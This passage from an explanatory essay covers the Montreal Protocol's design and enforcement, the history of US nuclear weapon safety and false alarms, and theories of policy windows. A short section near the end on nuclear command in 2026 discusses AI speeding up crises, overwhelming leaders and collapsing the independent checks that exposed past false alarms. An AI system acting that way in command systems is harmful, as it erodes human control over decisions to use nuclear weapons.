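In this example, the trade rules also make each country lose 1 for every country on the other side of the trade barrier. If six of the other nine have joined, a country that stays out gets 6 from their cuts but loses 6 in trade. If it joins, it gets 7 from the cuts, pays 4 for its own, and loses 3 in trade with the three countries still outside.

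| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade rules | Stay out, no trade rules | Join, with trade rules | Stay out, with trade rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

With the trade rules, a country does better by joining once at least seven others have joined. With fewer than six others, joining is worse than it would be without the rules, because the first members cut themselves off from most of their trading partners. The rules would therefore have discouraged countries from going first if the treaty had bound them immediately.

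The negotiators dealt with this by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a similar rule requiring eight countries makes it safe to join early, because a country that ratifies while there are too few members loses nothing, and once there are enough, it is better off as a member.

It is hard to tell how much the trade rules mattered, because so many countries joined that members rarely had to apply them. South Korea is the clearest case of a country they influenced. It had been building up its own CFC industry but also exported cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992 partly to protect those exports. Other countries may have joined because substitutes had become cheaper or because they could get help with the cost of switching.

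### Time and money for poorer countries

China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, did not join the 1987 treaty at first. Both planned to make millions of refrigerators, and industrialised countries had caused almost all the damage until then. The treaty gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to meet each limit, but China and India also wanted help paying for the switch to substitutes.

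The London meeting created what became the Multilateral Fund. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992 respectively. The fund pays only the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Industrialised and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the work.

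The trade rules might have forced poorer countries to join even without the money, but the treaty could then have left them worse off than no treaty. Suppose that one of the ten countries is poor and values each country's cuts at only 0.2. If everyone joins, it gains 2 but spends 4 on its own cuts. It would still join, because it would otherwise lose its trade with the other nine, but it would have good reason to resent the treaty. If the other nine pay it a total of 3, it gains 1 overall. Each of the nine pays a third of a unit and gains 1 from the poor country's cuts.

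The fund now also pays for cuts in HFCs. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world production and consumption of these gases peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that the fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries. The amendment should prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026).

But donors have become less generous. The treaty's experts estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported during the negotiations in Kigali in November 2026. Governments agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate, and only $360 million of it is new money. The Ozone Secretariat nonetheless called the package adequate.

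### Help first for countries that miss a deadline

A country that expects to miss a deadline can report itself to a committee of ten governments, and they work out a plan together. Members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade ozone-depleting chemicals with them, but they usually offer help first.

Russia tested this approach in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. Its economy had collapsed, and smugglers were already selling Russian CFCs in the West. The other members restricted Russia's exports and supported international funding for its switch away from CFCs. Donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

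Being lenient with Russia could have encouraged other countries to delay and wait for money. But expelling it would have left one of the largest remaining producers outside the rules. Donors also tied their payments to closing the factories.

### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed controls for years before supporting international limits in September 1986. Some European officials suspected that it had profitable substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. In a 1997 article on the company's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont stood to gain from replacing a cheap commodity with more expensive chemicals that its competitors would find hard to match. Parson puts the events in the opposite order, saying that companies developed substitutes because they expected regulation.

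| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1981 | DuPont stops most of its research on substitutes, which would cost several times as much as CFCs |
| 1986 | DuPont resumes the research and says substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation creates a market |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| January 1988 | CFC producers start a joint programme to test whether the substitutes are toxic |
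| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman refuses a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase them out, nine days after a scientific panel reports ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere |
| Around the end of 1990 | The first large factories for HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, open |

These dates suggest that DuPont did not have a finished product in 1986. It started toxicity tests 16 months later and still refused to give up CFCs in March 1988. The refusal could have been a bargaining position, but the tests and the factories took years regardless of the company's motives.

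The suspicion was still partly right. DuPont's chemists had known since the 1970s about HFC-134a, a good candidate to replace CFCs, and the company could expect to sell it at a much higher price if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also had a reason to prefer a treaty to a national law. An environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, and rules that applied only in the United States would have helped DuPont's foreign competitors.

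Regulation therefore made a known chemical worth producing. It also prompted companies that used CFCs but didn't make them to look for alternatives. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean some of its circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel. DuPont's plans can't explain AT&T's announcement, since AT&T only bought CFCs.

### Costs, benefits and the comparison with Kyoto

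Even some American officials doubted that a treaty was worth the money. In 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that such estimates explain why the United States led the effort to protect the ozone layer but rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. He took the ozone figures from the EPA and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

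| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries taking part | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same limits, adopted by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The middle row matters most because it shows that, by the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. It therefore hardly faced the free-rider problem, and it could press others to join without risking a loss if they refused.

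These figures are rough. Most of the ozone benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many in the distant future, so the total depends on how much a life saved a century from now counts today. But even if the EPA overstated the benefit by a factor of 50, acting alone would still have been worthwhile. The Kyoto estimate is more fragile, because the treaty set no limits on emissions from developing countries and required only modest cuts elsewhere. A different climate treaty, or a higher estimate of the damage from warming, would have changed the comparison.

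Costs also limit what trade rules can achieve. If cutting emissions costs 14 in the ten-country example instead of 4, each country loses 4 when all of them join, and each does better by staying out, even with the trade rules. Kyoto had no such rules, which Barrett considers a serious flaw. But on Sunstein's figures, adding them would have meant threatening the United States until it accepted a bad deal.

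Sunstein's argument explains American policy better than it explains other governments' policies. Britain and France also expected to avoid many cancers, yet they resisted strong controls until late in the negotiations. The $21 billion cost was low partly because companies expected to find substitutes, which they had little reason to develop until governments threatened to act.

### The return of CFC-11

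By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all production of CFCs, including in developing countries. Scientists could check whether countries were obeying, because a long-lived gas disappears from the air at a predictable rate. In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. Old foam and refrigerators still leak, so some emissions are normal, but these emissions should shrink every year.

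In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at NOAA, and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 came from eastern Asia, because it arrived with other pollutants from there. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper.

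In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 worldwide emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

Nobody has fully accounted for the rest of the increase, because large parts of the world are too far from any monitoring station. The official reports would not have revealed the problem. Even with the measurements, the increase went unpublished for about six years after it began.

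Scientists now see a similar mismatch for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making another refrigerant. The air contains more of it than countries' reported emissions would account for. At the November 2026 meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

### The exemption for feedstocks

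Factories also use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The treaty exempts this use from its production limits. In the 1990s the exemption looked harmless, because the chemical reactions were supposed to consume nearly all of the feedstock. The treaty's technology panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent, and people expected feedstock use to decline. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, was mainly a raw material for CFCs, which were being phased out.

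Both expectations were wrong. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. It estimates typical losses at 3.6 per cent of production: 2.5 per cent during manufacture, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent during conversion into the final product. It puts losses of carbon tetrachloride at 4.3 per cent.

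Some of the growth comes from replacing other harmful gases. Manufacturers need carbon tetrachloride to make many of the newest refrigerants, which are taking over from HFCs. They also use an HCFC to make a plastic for electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected how leaks at the present rate would affect the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions. That amount would return to its 1980 level in 2066 if losses were 0.5 per cent, but not until 2073 at current rates, a delay of about 7 years (range 6 to 11). Ozone itself should recover earlier in those regions, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone.

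The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) had estimated that ending feedstock emissions would bring this date forward by almost four years. The newer estimate is higher, but it depends on forecasts of what industry will make decades from now. Tonnage also exaggerates the growth in feedstock use, because much of that growth came from chemicals that do less damage to ozone. Weighted by that damage, feedstock use in 2022 was still below its 1993 peak.

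Companies could probably reduce the leaks. Reported emissions in the European Union were only 0.03 per cent of the feedstock used in 2024. If that figure is accurate, current losses elsewhere are not inevitable, but the experience with CFC-11 is a reason to check such reports against measurements of the air.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Under the treaty, chlorine in the lower atmosphere from the chemicals it controls has been falling by about 15 parts per trillion a year, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2023). That is roughly 0.5 per cent of all the chlorine there. The decline is so slow that the weather largely determines whether one year's ozone hole is bigger or smaller than the last.

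The ozone hole changed greatly from 2025 to 2026, even though ozone-depleting chemicals had not increased. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) between 7 September and 13 October.

NOAA attributes the difference to the polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps cold air over Antarctica. Large atmospheric waves usually rise from below and disturb these winds. In August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak, so the vortex stayed wide and the clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone could form over a larger area. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

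Area is also only one measure of the damage. Scientists draw the edge of the hole where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*), so a wide hole can still be fairly shallow. The 2026 hole was shallower than other large ones, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). The lowest reading at the South Pole was 105 units, on 17 October.

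Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, and colleagues estimated in 2009 what would have happened if there had been no controls and production of the chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The global average in 2065 would be about 100 Dobson units, similar to the lowest reading at the South Pole in 2026. People in a city such as Washington could get sunburnt in about five minutes.

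This overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have restricted CFCs eventually, as the damage became obvious. But these gases last 50 or 100 years, so a late ban would still have left people with a badly damaged ozone layer for generations.

Keeping the ozone layer's recovery on course now depends on measurements that governments are struggling to maintain. In September, Arete News reported WMO's warning that the monitoring network was shrinking. Two months later, governments at the Kigali meeting discussed building stations in regions with few or none, particularly in the Global South. They agreed that the gaps mattered but could not agree on how countries would host the stations, and the Ozone Secretariat recorded no decision. They also did not agree on stronger measures against illegal trade in the chemicals.

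## Building safety into a system nobody will give up: nuclear weapons and their command

The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer by getting rid of the dangerous products. Nuclear-armed governments have refused to give up their weapons, so engineers had to make accidents less likely while thousands of weapons stayed ready for use. In one way this was easier than protecting the ozone layer, because a country that makes its own weapons safer gets much of the benefit without waiting for others. Yet American engineers worked out a much safer electrical design in 1972, and only about half of the country's weapons had it in 1990. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, since the Soviet Union and Russia have released far less about their accidents.

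### Always and never

In the earliest bombs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the conventional explosives until shortly before use, so a fire or crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which hold the nuclear core permanently inside a shell of conventional explosive. They could be readied faster and needed less maintenance, but each contained everything required for a nuclear explosion. In 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to a declassified record in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

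That October, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a RAND study, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. It also recommended more sensors that would stop a warhead from firing unless it had gone through the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, describes its task as "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work if the president authorises its use, and never otherwise. The two demands conflict, because any device that can block an accidental detonation might also block an intended one. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, wrote in 1959 about balancing safety against reliability and quick reaction. That year a Sandia study concluded that absolute safety was impossible as long as the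 weapons had to be ready for use, and warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a nuclear war.

### Three crashes

The US Air Force kept some B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. Three crashes of these B-52s did the most to change how engineers and officials thought about safety.

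On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The breakup pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, just as a deliberate release would have. Its parachute opened, and it went through the normal arming steps as it fell. One switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion, according to two Sandia reports that the National Security Archive (2022) published. The second bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the electrical contacts inside.

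According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Sandia safety specialist Parker Jones later wrote that three of the four safety devices on the first Goldsboro bomb had failed. The type of switch that did work had failed in other incidents.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. Three of the B-52's four nuclear bombs fell on land. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium, a poisonous radioactive metal, around the village. The fourth bomb fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it.

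On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, killing one of the crew. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice. The Air Force kept a bomber over Thule to watch a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the station and the bomber watching it, and commanders in the United States might then have concluded that a war had begun. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on alert soon afterwards.

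### Locks, links and numerical standards

None of the three crashes caused a nuclear explosion, partly because of a principle called one-point safety. A nuclear weapon's conventional explosives have to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. A crash or a bullet is likely to set them off at a single point. Designers therefore shaped the weapons so that a blast starting at one point would squeeze the core too unevenly to cause a nuclear explosion. The American standard allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an accident would release nuclear energy equal to more than 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT.

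One-point safety doesn't stop the conventional explosives from scattering plutonium. The weapons laboratories addressed that risk by developing explosives that are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. These contain about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so they make a warhead heavier.

The coded locks that Iklé had proposed, which became known as permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. They were meant for weapons stationed abroad, which allied soldiers, thieves or a rogue officer might try to use. But a lock designed to stop people may not prevent an accidental detonation in a fire, when electricity can reach the detonators by an unplanned route.

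In March 1968, two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons laboratories, set numerical limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the letter in which he set them. In normal conditions, such as storage and routine transport, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident, though the weapon does not have to work afterward.

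The United States then had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. If each had exactly met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of any of them detonating in normal conditions during its lifetime would have been 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or about 1 in 33,000.

Engineers could not prove by testing alone that a weapon met these limits. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident was below one in a million, they would have had to put about three million weapons through accidents without a nuclear detonation. Sandia instead looked for a design simple enough for engineers to predict how it would fail. It had such a design by 1972, and the first bombs to use it entered service in 1977.

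The design places the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One opens the path when it receives a coded signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. The other responds only to the motion of a real flight to a target. The barrier also encloses a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A hot enough fire therefore disables the weapon before the switches fail.

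A second switch can make accidental arming much less likely with only a small loss of reliability. Suppose each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting power through by accident, and the same chance of blocking it when the president has ordered an attack. If the two switches fail independently, adding the second cuts the chance of accidental arming to 1 in a million. The chance that the weapon fails when ordered rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

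### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Whether the switches fail independently matters a great deal. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will all fail together once in a billion. But if one accident in 10,000 is of a kind that defeats all three at once, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 10,000.

| Safeguards, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause of 1 in 10,000 |
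|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

With the shared cause, the total risk for three safeguards is about 100,000 times higher than the simple multiplication gives. The third safeguard barely reduces the risk, and a fourth or fifth would barely reduce it further. Halving the chance of the shared cause would halve the risk.

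Goldsboro was an accident of this kind. Several of the bomb's safety devices were meant to detect that a crew had released it, and the break-up of the aircraft resembled a release closely enough to defeat them together. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) gives another reason to expect shared causes: a single accident can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, in the worst possible order. When Sandia's engineers burned and crushed the parts, the parts behaved unpredictably. Designers had once assumed that heat would break the circuit by melting soldered joints, but a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity.

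More switches of the same type might all fail in the same fire, but the weak link makes the fire itself disable the weapon. It has to sit close to the strong links so that both get hot together.

### Who resisted, and why it took so long

In 1973 Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development and read the reports of past accidents. He required all new designs to use the safer electrical system. He also wanted the military to modify or retire the older weapons, but that proved much harder.

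Other Sandia managers objected that this would imply the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years, and that it would take money from research. They expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually. In 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for nuclear weapons, naming seven types of air-dropped weapon that needed attention. The written warning made it harder for officials to say later that they had not known.

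Sandia's engineers also took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings in Washington. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, wrote a history of this work that the National Security Archive obtained. He recalled that some defence officials reacted angrily because they took the briefing as a challenge to how they managed the weapons. Air Force officers had earlier resented Sandia staff calling one safety device a "goofproofer".

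Officials also pointed out that no weapon had ever detonated by accident, and decided that there was time for more studies and gradual improvement. The physicist Kidder's report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, likewise called the nuclear safety record perfect. But this record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Donnell counts 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons. Even if each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about 5 per cent. The record rules out very dangerous weapons, but it can't show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

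Peurifoy and his colleagues worried most about the SRAM, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood fuelled and loaded beside runways. In September 1980 one of these bombers caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for hours while the wind kept the flames away from its nuclear weapons. A few days later a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, killing one man and throwing its warhead out of the silo. The SRAM stayed on alert for almost ten more years.

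In 1988 Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, led a government review that found attention to safety had "waned". Little changed until the following year, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and Peurifoy had half an hour to brief him. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. In May 1990 The Washington Post made the problem public, with Peurifoy as an important source. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the SRAM off the alert bombers.

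Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to investigate. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), found that 52 per cent of American weapons had the modern electrical system. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed. The panel wanted to require designers to prove a weapon safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It also called for independent "red teams" to look for flaws, with direct access to the leaders of both responsible departments. Existing safety groups consisted largely of officers whose careers depended on the services that used the weapons.

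By the mid-1990s the military had dealt with most of the Drell panel's concerns, partly by retiring old weapons, according to a later assessment also called *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Peurifoy's persistence mattered, but so did the end of the Cold War, which made it easier to give up weapons and readiness. Changes in how the military handled the weapons may have improved safety as much as the new devices did. The panel recorded no accidents that scattered plutonium after the armed alert flights stopped in 1968, nine years before the first bomb with Sandia's new system entered service.

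### False alarms and the hotline

Better locks and switches made accidental detonation less likely, but they cannot stop a government from starting a nuclear war, whether on purpose or because it wrongly believes an attack has begun. In either case the order is genuine, and the safety devices are designed to allow the weapons to be used on a genuine order.

Early-warning systems have produced several serious false alarms. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so officers had only minutes to judge each alarm.

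| Date | What the system showed | Cause | Why officers doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Data simulating an attack had entered the live system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip costing 46 cents | Screens at different command posts disagreed, and the sensors showed nothing |
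| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Five missiles made little sense as a first strike, and the satellites were new |

In the two American cases, officers could check the screens against sensors that did not share the fault. In the Soviet case, the fault was in the satellite system itself, and ground radars could not have confirmed an attack until several minutes later. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false before he could be sure, and later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about even.

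The two superpowers also made it easier to clear up misunderstandings. They set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In a 1971 agreement they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might cause a nuclear detonation, and to give notice of some missile tests. A 1988 agreement extended the notice requirement to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Such agreements are relatively easy to reach because both sides gain from them, even if they trust each other little.

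A warning still has to reach the right person. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the message had not reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Nuclear rivals also don't always warn each other promptly. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile without a nuclear warhead into Pakistan and took two days to admit it.

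### Do dangerous organisations learn?

Researchers have disagreed about whether organisations can run such systems safely for long. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents despite constant danger. This "high-reliability" school attributed the low number of accidents to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, thorough training and learning from mistakes. By contrast, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose operators have little time to step in.

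The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school. But he found many close calls in the military's records, and came to think that Perrow's view explained them better. He argued that organisations have reason to hide their failures, because reporting them can damage careers and budgets, and that they then repeat mistakes they never properly examined.

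On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two. In 1979, simulated data caused another false alarm, this time across the whole warning system.

Sagan also argued that backup systems can create new dangers, because they make the whole system harder to understand and may encourage people to take more risks. For example, the bomber over Thule was there to prevent a mistaken response to a silent radar station, but its crash could have caused such a response.

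The history of weapon safety supports Sagan's account of how organisations behave. Officials responsible for the weapons knew about serious flaws in 1974 and left many in place until 1990. The Air Force did end its alert flights, and engineers did build much safer weapons, but the largest changes came after public accidents or outside pressure. Good habits also did not always last. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it, and the missiles sat for hours without proper guard.

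The lack of a nuclear war so far is also weak evidence about the future. The engineer Martin Hellman points out that if deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding one for 85 years would be 0.99 to the power of 85, or about 43 per cent. No such war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, but that is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 4 per cent as well as with a risk thousands of times smaller.

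### Nuclear command in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

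On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New START provided for inspections and exchanges of data, although these had stopped by 2023, before the treaty ended. Without them, each side knows less about the other's forces and has more reason to assume the worst in a crisis. The end of the treaty did not make any individual weapon more likely to detonate by accident, and the 1971 and 1988 agreements were separate from New START.

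Governments are also deciding how much to use AI in nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle. Other countries have no way to verify these promises.

Keeping a person in charge may also not be enough. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. The United States is modernising its command and warning systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how these systems process and verify information. It could help officers recognise a false alarm sooner. But if one AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment,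 an error in that system could affect everything the officers saw. They would lose the independent check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

In December 2021 Congress ordered an independent "fail-safe" review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new reviews that take AI into account in every country with nuclear weapons.

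## Why some alarms lead to action and others do not

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger clear to the public and governments without being the catastrophe itself. The two American nuclear weapon accidents of September 1980 look like warning shots, but the SRAM missile stayed on alert bombers for almost ten more years. Political scientists have an explanation for such delays, although it is easier to apply to past events than to future ones.

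### How a policy window opens

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US government takes up some problems and ignores others. He drew on the "garbage can" theory of organisations from 1972. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) quotes that theory's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon rejected the idea that officials notice a problem, compare the possible solutions and pick the best.

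*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes in detail the three "streams" in Kingdon's theory. In the problem stream, officials have time for only a few of the many issues they could attend to. A disaster can draw their attention to an issue, but that attention soon fades unless the disaster confirms a worry that people already had.

In the policy stream, researchers, civil servants and campaigners work on proposals for years. They circulate papers, testify at hearings and revise their ideas until other specialists get used to them, a process Kingdon called "softening up". A proposal has a better chance if it would work in practice at a tolerable cost, and if the public and elected politicians are likely to accept it. Softening up takes much longer than a burst of public attention lasts, so it has to start before the alarm.

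The politics stream determines whether the people in power want to act. An election, a change in the public mood or pressure from interest groups can give them a reason. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists.

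The SRAM case fits this account well. Sandia's engineers had reported the problem in writing and had a solution long before a senator's interest and the end of the Cold War changed the politics. Bob Peurifoy, who kept pressing the issue, was the policy entrepreneur.

Kingdon's theory may fit past decisions too easily, since almost any of them can be described as the meeting of a problem, a solution and favourable politics. Researchers applied it in 311 studies between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars use it superficially because its concepts are so flexible. Using the theory to predict a decision would require defining favourable politics beforehand, so it is more useful as advice on what to prepare.

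### Which events hold attention

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory easier to test. He compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. Under his definition, the harm also falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

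The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 had all these features. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention, but they seldom lead to new laws, because opponents promote rival accounts of the problem.

DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, cite evidence that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change by itself. More often, experience builds up over several events. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything, since it may only increase funding for existing programmes.

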